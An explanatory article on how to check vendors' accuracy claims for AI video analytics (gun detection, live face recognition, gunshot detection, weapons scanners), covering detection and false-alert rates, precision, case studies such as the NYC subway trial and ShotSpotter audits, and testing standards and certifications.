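# Verifying vendor accuracy claims for AI video surveillance

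## AI video analytics and the claims made for them

AI video analytics is software that analyses camera footage and raises an alert when it detects a specified object, person or behaviour, such as a drawn gun, a man climbing a fence at night or a face on a police list. Schools, shops, transit agencies and police forces buy it largely because nobody can watch all the cameras they already own. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2019) quotes US Justice Department experts who warned that most people's attention to monitor screens falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes.

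Software does not tire, but it makes two kinds of mistakes. It can miss a target that is there, or raise a false alert when no target is there. Many vendors say these mistakes are so rare that a customer can act on an alert more or less as it arrives. To check such a claim, a buyer has to know where mistakes can arise between the camera and the response, and which of them the vendor's figure includes.

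### From camera to response

Suppose a man walks into a school lobby holding a pistol. A ceiling camera sends video to a computer, where detection software analyzes it frame by frame. Omnilert, a Virginia company that sells gun detection to schools, says in *AI Gun Detection Technology* that its software finds a human body, searches near it for anything like a firearm, and tracks both across frames to work out whether the person is brandishing a gun.

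The model outputs a score for how strongly the picture resembles what it learned to recognise as a gun. The software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise nothing happens, and nobody learns that there was anything to look at.

The alert usually goes first to an operator, who reviews it and decides what to do. ZeroEyes (2026), another gun-detection company, staffs its own operations centre with police and military veterans. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reports that reviewers at the security firm VOLT AI watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. Omnilert's customers can choose to review the alerts themselves, so the reviewer may be a school employee with other duties. Once the operator confirms a gun, the school and the police are notified, and someone goes to the lobby. ZeroEyes says in its FAQ that the time to dispatch is three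 to five seconds at best.

Gun detection can fail before the software has a usable image of the weapon to analyze. ZeroEyes does not detect holstered or concealed weapons, and as a rule of thumb the gun must fill at least 0.1% of the frame. In a full high-definition picture, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a patch about 45 pixels square. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old, while Omnilert's system was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that Omnilert confirmed he had not brandished the pistol in view of any camera running gun detection, so even a flawless model would have missed him.

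Almost none of the footage that a gun-detection system analyses shows a gun. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* reports more than seven trillion frames analysed and 4,659 notifications to customers in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly one notification for every 1.5 billion frames. The published figures omit detections that the company's analysts reviewed and rejected.

### What the products look for

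Video gun detection can detect a gun only if it is visible. The walk-through scanners that Evolv sells to schools are a different technology, which uses electromagnetic fields to search for hidden weapons. Video gun detection runs on cameras the customer already has, which keeps it fairly cheap. Igbonoba gives yearly prices per camera stream of $385 for VOLT AI in one Texas school district and $500 for Omnilert.

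Intrusion detection is simpler in concept. The customer marks out a zone and sets the hours, and the software raises an alert when a person or vehicle enters. By 2019, according to Stanley, vendors were already selling detectors for loitering, walking the wrong way and abandoned objects. Behaviour detection has since spread to fights, medical emergencies and shoplifting. Scylla, for example, sells software designed to detect a shopper taking an item and putting it into a bag. Shoplifting is hard to define this way, because a customer who puts a jar into her own tote on the way to the till has done what the software is designed to detect but has stolen nothing.

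Live face recognition compares each passing face with a watchlist, the faces its operator wants to find. On 6 January 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran it for six hours on the High Street in Ilford with a watchlist of 16,843. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that the system scanned about 18,285 faces and raised 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests. Retrospective face recognition is used after an event. An investigator takes a face from CCTV, a phone or a video doorbell and searches a database for it. British police use the Police National Database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The search returns possible matches, but the person is not there for an officer to approach.

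Number-plate readers turn a picture of a plate into characters and check them against a list of wanted vehicles. Scylla and several competitors sell plate reading as one module among many.

The products described so far detect a fixed list of targets. Vision-language models, which developers train on images and text together, have no such list, and users give them commands in everyday speech, according to the ACLU of Florida. In November 2025 the trade site SecurityInformed reported that Ambient.ai, a US security company, had begun letting operators customise alerts in natural language. The chip-maker NVIDIA promotes a different arrangement, in which an ordinary detector raises a preliminary alert and a vision-language model then answers a written question about whether the event is real. This flexibility makes accuracy claims harder to check, because a guard can type in a description that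 the vendor may never have tested, even if it tested "person with a gun" thoroughly.

### Misses, false alerts and the threshold

Suppose a gun detector examines 1,000 short clips, and a gun is visible in 20 of them. The base rate, the share of examined items that contain the target, is 2%, far higher than any school would see. The table gives invented results for the same software at two thresholds.

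| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a gun: alert | 16 | 19 |
| Clips with a gun: no alert (misses) | 4 | 1 |
| Clips without a gun: alert (false alerts) | 5 | 49 |
| Clips without a gun: no alert | 975 | 931 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False alert rate, per clip examined | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Precision | 76% | 28% |
| Share of all clips classified correctly | 99.1% | 95.0% |

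The detection rate is the share of real target events for which the system raises an alert, here 16 of 20 at the stricter threshold and 19 of 20 at the lenient one. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts per stated unit, which is a clip in this example but elsewhere may be a person scanned or a camera per day. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 19 of 68 at the lenient threshold. Lowering the threshold detects three more events but adds 44 false alerts.

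The bottom row shows what many people would call accuracy, but it is a poor guide. Software that never raised an alert would miss every gun and still classify 98% of these clips correctly, a higher share than under the lenient setting.

Real products show the same trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), using video of 401 volunteers who made nearly 4,000 passes in front of police cameras in London and Cardiff. It ran the footage against a watchlist of about 180,000 images, once with the volunteers' photographs included, to measure detection, and once without them, to count false alerts. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised 93.8% of the passes and raised 48 false alerts. At 55, it recognised 89.3% and raised seven, and at 63, it recognised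 83.1% and raised none. Eliminating all 48 false alerts therefore increased the share of missed passes from about one in sixteen to about one in six. The laboratory expects a watchlist one tenth as long to produce about one tenth of the false alerts.

Gun-detection vendors tend to accept more false alerts in order to miss fewer guns. Omnilert says it builds its system to flag anything resembling a gun for human review, because a missed gun is much worse than a false alert. ZeroEyes also prioritizes detection over avoiding false positives, which its analysts filter out. This choice is defensible, but it means the precision a customer experiences depends heavily on the people doing the filtering.

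A system can perform well on one measure of accuracy while its performance on another is poor or unknown. In January 2026, Sussex Police called their live face recognition "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts in three months had picked out someone on the watchlist, the trade site Biometric Update reported. That is perfect precision, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed among the 180,000 faces it scanned.

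A system can have a very low false alert rate and still have low precision if few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police had almost exactly the same rate in a trial at London stations, with one false alert in over 330,000 faces. But that trial produced no correct alerts, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), so its precision was zero. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did, and the false alert rate does not show which.

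### What vendors claim

The most common claim is a single accuracy percentage. Facewatch (2023), a British company that sells live face recognition to shops, announced that it was achieving 99.87% accuracy "in live conditions". Its main algorithm came from the developer SAFR. SAFR's *Computer vision to enhance security and user experience* gives the same figure as a score on LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a standard collection of photographs. Facewatch cited no live test, and its figure is most likely the LFW score rather than a result from shops.

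A later Facewatch post, *I never expected to be attacked. It was incredibly upsetting*, raised the figure to 99.98% for the primary algorithm alone. In July 2026 Biometric Update gave the same figure, but for two algorithms and human review combined. Adding a second algorithm and a human reviewer would be unlikely to leave the accuracy unchanged to two decimal places.

Scylla claims 97.3% for its shoplifting detector and 99.9% for its intrusion detector without saying what either figure is a percentage of. For its gun detector, it claims 0.1 false positives per camera per day, which is more useful because a customer could count them.

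A second type of claim is "no bias". In the same August 2023 post, Facewatch called racial bias in modern algorithms "pretty much eliminated". Its main evidence was a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Facewatch said could detect no difference in false positives between groups for developers such as SAFR. *Response from Clearview AI to allegations that it enables surveillance* (Ton-That, 2022), by Clearview's chief executive, also cites NIST for "no detectable racial bias". Failing to detect a difference in one test is weaker evidence than showing there is none, and neither company's statement covers a particular customer's cameras, settings and watchlists.

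Vendors also promise fewer false alarms. On its 2026 website, Scylla claims to filter out "up to 99.95%" of them. Ambient.ai's *AI Info* advertises a reduction of 90–95%, but only for alarms from doors forced or held open, so the figure doesn't measure how often the company's gun or assault detection is wrong. Any such percentage depends on how many false alarms the old system produced. It also doesn't count missed incidents, so software that discarded every alarm would achieve a 100% reduction.

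The last type is "human verified". ZeroEyes (2025) promises in a leaflet that a trained analyst verifies every alert, a claim about procedure that is fairly easy to check. On the web page for its operations centre, the company goes much further and writes that human verification "ensures zero false positives". But people reviewing a few seconds of video make mistakes, or at least pass on alerts a school would rather not have received. The Texas district that uses VOLT AI, which also has human reviewers, told Igbonoba of alerts for a toy gun, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle. Whether those count as false positives depends on whether the target is a gun or something that looks like one, and a vendor that counts replicas as successes will report a better record.

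### Who relies on the claims

A high-trust claim is a vendor's statement that its alerts are reliable enough to act on with little further checking. Whether a claim is high-trust depends less on the accuracy figure than on what the vendor tells customers to do with the alerts. Omnilert advises people who receive its detections to decide with caution, which requires little trust, but it also promises "near-zero false positives" in *Seamless Integration of Leading AI Gun Detection and Full-Scale Emergency Management*. ZeroEyes makes about as high-trust a claim as a vendor can, saying in its FAQ that an alert from the company "is a real threat that requires a response".

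School officials are the most exposed buyers, since few of them can test software and, as the school-safety consultant Ken Trump told Igbonoba, the market is largely unregulated. Legislators are also an audience, and the Iowa Legislature's website hosts a ZeroEyes brochure, *Proactive Protection from Gun Violence*, which promises that human verification will "ensure no false alerts". Ambient.ai wrote *AI Info* to tell chatbots how to describe the company to people who ask. It lists the 90–95% reduction in false alarms as a strength to mention, but omits the reference to doors.

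Vendors' accuracy claims also affect people who never saw the sales material. Facewatch plans to have its system call the police directly when it matches the most serious offenders, within about four seconds, and the officers who respond will know little beyond the alert. When an alert is wrong, the person it flagged suffers the consequences. Police handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint outside Kenwood High School near Baltimore after Omnilert's software misclassified a crisp packet as a gun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match.

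The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against some vendors over unsupported claims, but schools have little evidence that doesn't come from the vendors themselves. In February 2026, Undark reported finding no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detection system works, in schools or elsewhere.

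## Turning an accuracy claim into a statement that can be tested

A school cannot prove a gun-detection brochure's "99% accurate" claim wrong, because the vendor hasn't said 99% of what. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, a student holds a pistol in view for 20 seconds, and the software recognises the gun in 40 of the 200 frames. The software has missed the gun in 80% of the frames but still detected the event, since one alert is enough.

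The choice of unit can also hide false alerts. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 864,000 frames a day. Software that classified 99.999% of them correctly would get about nine wrong. If each wrong frame caused a false alert, 100 cameras would produce more than 800 false alerts a day.

### What a testable claim must specify

One of the industry's better-worded promises is for ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones, sold by SoundThinking, that picks up loud bangs and alerts the police to gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives the standard that the police added to their contract in 2021. ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire incidents inside the coverage areas and locate them to within 25 metres, provided the shooter used standard ammunition above .25 calibre and no suppressor.

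That wording specifies the target, the unit (an incident, however many rounds are fired), the place and the margin of error. It also identifies the excluded cases, so a buyer can ask how much they matter. Excluding small calibres probably matters little, because only about 5% of the handguns traced in US crimes are that small, according to VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a review for the Manhattan Institute.

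A claim for a video gun detector needs the same details, starting with whether a replica counts as a gun. It also needs measurable viewing conditions. ZeroEyes' requirement that the weapon fill 0.1% of the frame is measurable, but its requirement for "adequate lighting" is not. An older page, ZeroEyes' *FAQs*, makes the bolder claim that "if a human eye can identify the gun" the company's AI can detect it. That claim is testable because one clip in which people could identify the gun and the software could not detect it would disprove it.

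Averages can hide the effect of conditions. In 2022 ShotSpotter met its 90% target everywhere in New York except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of twelve months. The company blamed noise, construction and the density of buildings around Harlem.

If a claim doesn't state the threshold, a vendor can take its detection rate from one setting and its false alert rate from another. Corsight, for example, could have combined its detection rate at a lenient setting in the British test with its zero false alerts at a strict one. ZeroEyes tunes its parameters separately for each camera, so a figure from one site may not hold at another.

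A test result also applies only to the version of the product that was tested. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, dismisses two live-fire tests of ShotSpotter from 1997 and 2006 partly because the company has since changed its hardware and software. In 2011 the company also moved the job of reviewing sounds from local police to its own staff. For face and number plate recognition, the claim must also give the size of the watchlist.

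The claim must also include a rule for who decides whether an alert was correct, and on what evidence. This is the weakest part of ShotSpotter's New York contract, and much of the argument about the product's accuracy is over how alerts are judged.

### The New York subway trial

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried out Evolv's walk-through weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The scanners aren't video analytics, but the police published the counts, which vendors of video analytics rarely do. According to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways*, the police paid nothing for the trial and released the results two months after it ended. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, their four-sentence statement reported 118 false positives and 12 knives in 2,749 scans, and the scanners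 found no guns.

Those counts support several very different figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert rate, per scan | 118 ÷ 2,749 | 4.3% | The police classified every alert correctly |
| Share of alerts that were false | 118 ÷ (118 + 12) | 91% | Each knife caused one alert and counts as a target |
| Share of scans "correct" | (2,749 − 118) ÷ 2,749 | 96% | The scanners missed nothing |
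| Detection rate | 12 ÷ (12 + missed weapons) | Unknown | – |

Evolv, whose marketing the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating, could have used this trial to call its scanners 96% accurate, while an opponent could have used it to say that 91% of their alerts were false. So few riders carried anything the scanners were meant to detect that a false alert rate of about 4% was enough to make nine in ten alerts false.

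The 96% figure is weak evidence that the scanner detects weapons. If the 12 knives were the only weapons, a scanner that never raised an alert would have been correct in 2,737 of the 2,749 scans, or 99.6%.

The 91% figure depends on what counts as a target. Police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry. Diane Akerman, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, argued in CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say* that the knives were probably legal, since the police mentioned no arrests. If Akerman is right and only guns and illegal knives count, all 130 alerts were false and the false alert rate rises to 4.7%.

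Nobody can calculate the detection rate, because nobody knows what the scanners missed. They detected half the knives if another 12 went through unnoticed, but only a tenth if 108 did. The police also did not say how many riders refused a scan. Anyone carrying a gun had a reason to refuse, so the trial may have left out the people the police wanted to find.

City Hall told CBS News that the scanners had served as a deterrent. That may be true, but if people with guns stayed away, a good scanner and a useless one would both have found none. To measure detection, the police would have had to send people through with weapons and count the alerts. CBS News filmed an armed officer setting off a scanner, which is one detection out of one attempt. The reporter's iPad also set off a scanner at two demonstrations two years apart.

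### Counting only the alerts that survive review

A vendor can improve its figures by counting alerts only after its own staff have removed the bad ones. ZeroEyes does this openly, and its promise of "zero false positives" covers only the alerts that its analysts pass on. Another version of the same web page says only that human verification "minimizes" false positives. That claim can't be tested because it includes no number, whereas a single false alert would disprove "zero". In its older *FAQs*, ZeroEyes answers a question about how many false positives and false negatives it gets by describing how it reduces false positives. It gives no figure for them and doesn't mention false negatives.

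Counting after review is reasonable when the school is buying the whole service, because the school receives only the alerts that the analysts send it. But the figure then describes the analysts as much as the software, and it would not apply to a customer who reviewed the alerts in-house. The difference can be large, as it is for ShotSpotter, which also uses human reviewers. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* reports that over eleven months of 2021 in Chicago, the company's reviewers rejected 648,332 of the sounds that its algorithm had classified as gunfire and passed 43,060 to the police, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

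Review can also turn a correct detection into a miss. The New York City Comptroller's monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 57 shootings that ShotSpotter's sensors picked up but its reviewers or software dismissed as something else. The sensors failed to detect another 156. A buyer therefore needs counts from before and after review, including how many detections the analysts rejected and how many of those were real.

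### Counting every undisputed alert as correct

For years SoundThinking has advertised ShotSpotter as 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. On the ShotSpotter website, the company describes these figures as "derived directly from police department reporting" and independently confirmed. The confirmation comes from *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned from the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics.

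The calculation starts when a police department reports a suspected error to SoundThinking. The company opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether there was an error. If it agrees, it classifies the error as a false alert, a missed shooting, a wrongly dismissed shooting or a wrong location. An alert that nobody disputes counts as correct. For 2022, Edgeworth reported 270,367 alerts, an accuracy of 97.63% and a false positive rate of 0.36%, or roughly 970 false alerts across all customers.

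To check whether departments that rarely complain were skewing the result, Edgeworth Analytics' earlier *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) removed the tenth of clients that reported the fewest potential errors. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, with the largest drop from 97.39% to 96.65%, so a few departments that seldom report errors are unlikely to account for the result. But this check only compares departments with one another, so it would not reveal the problem if nearly all of them report only a small fraction of the false alerts they receive.

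Many errors probably go unreported, because an officer who arrives at a street corner and finds nothing usually can't tell whether someone fired a gun there or let off a firecracker, and so has no error to report. *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) cites Chicago police data for 2020 and the first half of 2021. Officers found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts, or 91%. Those alerts did not lower the 97% accuracy figure unless the department reported them as errors.

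New York's auditors sorted the alerts into more categories. Of 940 that police responded to in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not classify the other 771. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unclassified alerts was a real shooting, to 95%, if all of them were. The unfounded alerts alone made up 5% of the total, about 14 times the rate that Edgeworth found across all customers, though one month in one city may not be typical.

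In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking's chief executive objected strongly to the audit, arguing that a lack of evidence doesn't show that no shooting took place (SoundThinking, 2024). Revolvers don't eject their casings, people who fire from cars drive away with theirs, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached recordings from unconfirmed alerts in which, it said, even an untrained listener could recognise gunshots.

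The company is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't a false one, so quoting the 13% as ShotSpotter's accuracy is a mistake. VerBruggen cites figures from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where police found distinct evidence of gunfire after 43% of alerts and proved only 1% false, with nearly all the rest inconclusive. But if nobody can tell what caused most of the noises, the company can't count them as successes either, which undermines the 97%.

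New York's contract has a worse version of the same flaw, because it counts every alert in the vendor's favour, whatever made the noise. It calculates performance as alerts divided by the sum of alerts, missed shootings and wrongly dismissed shootings. In Manhattan in July 2022, there were 95 alerts, seven misses and 11 wrong dismissals, for a score of 84%. Another 67 alerts, all for firecrackers, would have raised the score to 90%. SoundThinking nevertheless cited this contract term as evidence that ShotSpotter is "incredibly accurate".

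Customers' complaints are also a poor guide to missed shootings. Chicago's police and SoundThinking both said the sensors detected more than 97% of gunfire. Type Investigations (2024), working with South Side Weekly, checked this claim against police records from January 2023 to August 2024. The reporters excluded shootings indoors and in vehicles. They counted any ShotSpotter alert within half a mile and an hour of a known gun crime as a detection, a far looser test than the contract's 25 metres and 60 seconds. They found alerts for about 78% of the incidents, and the rate did not reach the contract's 90% in any month. When someone was shot, the rate was 70%.

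SoundThinking's lawyer called the underlying data selective and said Chicago police had never found the company in breach. The records don't show which shooters used suppressors or small calibres, so the contract may not cover some of the misses. But both are rare in Chicago shootings, so they probably can't explain a 12-point gap.

A staged test avoids most of this dispute because the testers know when each shot was fired. VerBruggen lists live-fire trials in which ShotSpotter identified from 70% of test shots in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. Those trials measure detection, but to measure false alerts, the testers would also have to set off firecrackers and nail guns.

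### A vague claim rewritten

Buyers can be as vague about accuracy as vendors. When Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, the mayor's office announced that it wanted technology that could detect incidents with 95% accuracy, Type Investigations reported. The city had just spent years in a dispute over what such a percentage means. It now plans to test products from several companies but has not set a firm date, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

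Suppose a vendor tells a school, "Our AI gun detection is 99% accurate." A version the school could test might read as follows, with invented numbers.

> Version 4.2 of the software, with its threshold fixed before testing begins and the vendor's usual reviewers on duty, will alert the school within ten seconds in at least 95 of 100 staged events. In each event, an actor in view of one of the school's 40 cameras holds a full-size replica pistol or rifle in the open for at least five seconds. The weapon fills at least 0.1% of the frame, and the light level is at least 100 lux. Over the next 30 school days, with the same version, threshold and cameras, the software will send the reviewers no more than 60 false alerts, or 0.05 per camera per day, and the reviewers will pass no more than two of them to the school. An alert is correct only if the video shows a firearm or a full-size replica. Alerts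 for toys, tools and musical instruments count as false. Two people chosen by the school and not paid by the vendor will classify every alert from the recorded video. If they cannot agree, the alert counts as false. The results will include every staged event, even if a camera or the network failed.

This claim is false if the system misses more than five events, if more than 60 false alerts reach the reviewers, or if more than two reach the school. It no longer includes the 99% figure because no single percentage can cover both missed guns and false alerts. A vendor of live face recognition would also have to state the size of the watchlist, and would need to test with volunteers whose photographs are on it instead of actors with replica guns.

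## Judging test results the vendor presents

When a buyer asks for a claim that specific, the vendor may respond with a certificate, a ranking or a laboratory report. Some of these are good evidence, but others, including an approval that gun-detection companies advertise heavily, come with no published accuracy figure.

### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems such as face recognition, distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations. The distinction applies equally well to gun and intrusion detection.

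In a technology evaluation, testers run an algorithm on stored images or video whose contents they already know. They can test hundreds of products on the same material and repeat the test whenever a new version comes out. Testing on location is much slower. Howell (2005) reported in *CCTV image library established* that trying a camera system in enough places and weather conditions could take up to a year, by which time newer technology had often overtaken it. But stored images test only the algorithm, so the results won't show whether a camera is badly placed, the network is slow or a reviewer dismisses a real gun.

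A scenario evaluation tests the whole system in a controlled setting, with people acting out the events. The testers know when each event happened, so they can count misses as well as detections. They learn much less about false alerts, because a few days with actors won't include all the harmless objects, such as umbrellas and trombones, that pass a school's cameras in a year. Actors may also make detection too easy, for instance by holding a replica gun up to the camera.

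An operational evaluation measures a system in real use. It is the best source of data on false alerts and reviewers' workload, but usually a poor one on misses, as in New York's subway trial of weapons scanners. The result also reflects one site's cameras and crowds.

Some tests combine these methods. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated Corsight's software using recordings of volunteers passing police cameras. The pictures were realistic and the number of targets was known, but the evaluation did not test how officers respond to an alert.

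### Face recognition

Face recognition has the best public testing of any product described here. In NIST's continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), developers submit their software and NIST runs it on its own computers, using images it does not share with them. NIST's equivalent for iris recognition, *IREX 10*, works the same way and accepts submissions at any time. Developers pay nothing because US taxpayers fund the tests.

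FRTE has two main parts. The one-to-one test checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. The one-to-many test searches a database for a face, which is much closer to what a watchlist system does. In both, NIST fixes the rate of false matches and reports how many true matches each algorithm misses. In 2024, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of true matches in a one-to-many test, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

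The images include visa photographs, police mugshots, webcam pictures and photographs from border crossings. Most of the people pictured were standing still for a camera, which shoppers and commuters seldom do.

NIST publishes results for each type of image, so several companies can truthfully advertise a leading position. In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in most of the one-to-many scenarios (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). One scenario involved searching a database of 12 million people (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026). Innovatrics says its results stood out in two categories, matching webcam pictures against mugshots and border photographs against visa photographs. ROC (2025) calls its product "the leading American-made solution", which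 excludes Idemia and every other foreign competitor from the comparison.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that Iris ID's best placing among more than 350 one-to-one algorithms was 112th. In that category, its algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches, with false matches held to one in a million comparisons. An algorithm that recognises about 99% of travellers may be good enough for many buyers, even if it ranks 112th.

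When NIST restarted its one-to-many fingerprint tests, which evaluate algorithms, it made clear that it was not evaluating the complete identification systems that police and passport agencies use. Yet an executive at the vendor Tech5 said customers use the results as a reference when choosing such systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*.

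### Intrusion, loitering and other behaviour

Britain built an early public benchmark for video analytics, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, or i-LIDS. Sage dates its first four scenarios to November 2006 and the first annual evaluations to 2007. Scenarios included a fenced "sterile zone" that nobody should enter, a parked vehicle and an abandoned bag. The Centre for Applied Science and Technology's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* describes about 24 hours of footage for each event-detection scenario, filmed from two or three camera views in the range of weather, light and crowding expected for that scenario.

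The centre stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, when BRE, a British test house, was still selling sterile-zone evaluations, presumably to vendors. A buyer who sees "i-LIDS approved" in a brochure should ask for the scenario and the date. Approval for detecting a man at a fence doesn't show that the software can detect abandoned bags, and a certificate from 2014 applies to software that is now twelve years old.

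South Korea has a similar scheme, run by the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). According to Venture Square's *Sage 'Safety', Korea Internet & Security Agency Certification Acquired*, it covers loitering, intrusion, abandonment, falling, fighting and arson, and a product must score at least 90% on each behaviour to be certified for it. The security company ADT Caps held certificates for four behaviours before adding another, according to Asia Business Daily's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*.

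KISA counts a detection as correct if it comes between two seconds before the event and ten seconds after it, according to Asia Business Daily's *U+ Intelligent CCTV Receives KISA Certification in Intrusion, Loitering, and Arson Detection*. A ten-second delay is reasonable for loitering but would be far too long for a gun, since the Antioch High School student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The certificate alone doesn't distinguish a product that scored 90% from one that scored 99%, so the buyer should ask for the score and the number of false alerts in the test.

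The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has also published an international standard, part 6 of its video surveillance series, IEC 62676. It came out on 18 February 2026, and BSI's catalogue lists it as current. European standards bodies approved it in March, and their members must adopt it nationally by 30 April 2027, according to the European edition of IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026).

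Part 6 sets out how to test and grade video analytics. It separates "core" capabilities, such as detecting that an object has stopped or changed direction, from "complex" ones, such as detecting loitering, tailgating or a person lying on the ground. It also adds a degree of difficulty for conditions such as night, bad weather, a shaking camera or a partly hidden target. The degree of difficulty is the most useful element to a buyer, because a grade earned indoors in good light is little evidence of how a system will perform at a windy perimeter fence. The annexes draw on i-LIDS and on Korean and Chinese test footage.

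IEC writes the test method but doesn't test products. It "does not provide any attestation of conformity", according to the standard's foreword, and leaves that to independent certification bodies. A vendor that advertises an "IEC-certified" detector should be able to name the body that tested it, the capabilities covered and the difficulty level.

### Guns

Public, independent benchmarks therefore exist for several behaviours, but none of the scenarios above involves a gun. The scope of IEC's part 6 mentions explosions, fires, floods and vehicle attacks, but not firearms. Its methods might still be adapted to guns, given suitable footage.

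Anyone can test a detector on gun images that academic researchers have published. But a vendor can also train its detector on those images, and a score on them would not measure the performance of its cameras or reviewers. NIST runs a test programme for face recognition, but there is no well-known equivalent that runs competing commercial gun detectors on the same hidden footage. Undark looked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of these products and found none, which is consistent with that gap.

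Commercial testers fill some of the gap. IPVM, an American trade publication, tests surveillance products itself and relies on subscriptions instead of vendors' advertising. This removes one conflict of interest but puts most of the results behind a paywall.

### What a SAFETY Act designation certifies

Gun-detection companies often point instead to an approval from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law. Omnilert (2025) described the act as one of the department's highest levels of accreditation when its product received a designation, and said recognition goes only to effective products. A similar announcement by Evolv led Potomac Officers Club to run the headline *Evolv Technology’s Weapon Detection Solution Meets DHS Performance Standards*.

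The designation mainly limits legal liability. Congress wanted to stop the fear of lawsuits from keeping anti-terrorism products off the market. Under DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), if someone sues over an act of terrorism in which a designated product was in use, the seller's liability cannot exceed the insurance DHS requires it to carry, and the court cannot award punitive damages. In Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*, ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said the designation "limits the liability" for customers such as schools.

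There are three levels of protection.

| Level | Products it suits | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing and evaluation | Not yet tested or used in real operations | Similar to designation, with more restrictions and normally for no more than 36 months |
| Designation | Some operational data and past use | Liability capped at the required insurance; no punitive damages |
| Certification | Substantial past use | Adds a presumption that the seller can use the "government contractor defense", which blocks many product-liability claims |

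The criteria for designation include proven usefulness and an evaluation of scientific studies, but a product need not meet every criterion. DHS may carry out its own studies but doesn't have to, and it may rely on test data from the seller. DHS tells applicants that the office handling applications will not accept samples of the technology, so the office works mainly from a written description and the supporting evidence.

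That evidence may well include an accuracy measurement. DHS says applications for designation typically contain operational data, which for a detector means figures such as the probability of detection and the false alarm rate in a realistic environment. The public doesn't see these figures, because entries in DHS's *Approved Technologies* describe only what a product does and when its protection expires. The same list includes security programmes for the Superdome in New Orleans and the Colorado Rockies' baseball stadium, and teams of explosive-detection dogs, so no single accuracy test could cover everything on it.

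A school considering a designated gun detector should ask the vendor for the test data in its application to DHS. It should also ask for the designation, because under the rules DHS must include performance criteria and limitations in it where practicable. If the vendor refuses both requests, the school knows only that DHS found the application good enough for liability protection.

The lowest level is even weaker evidence, because it is meant to let a company gather the data it needs for full designation. VOLT AI has held this trial-stage protection since July 2025, according to DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. ROC received it in July 2026 for ROC Watch, which detects both faces and firearms. ROC's strong NIST results apply to faces, so they aren't evidence of the firearm detector's accuracy.

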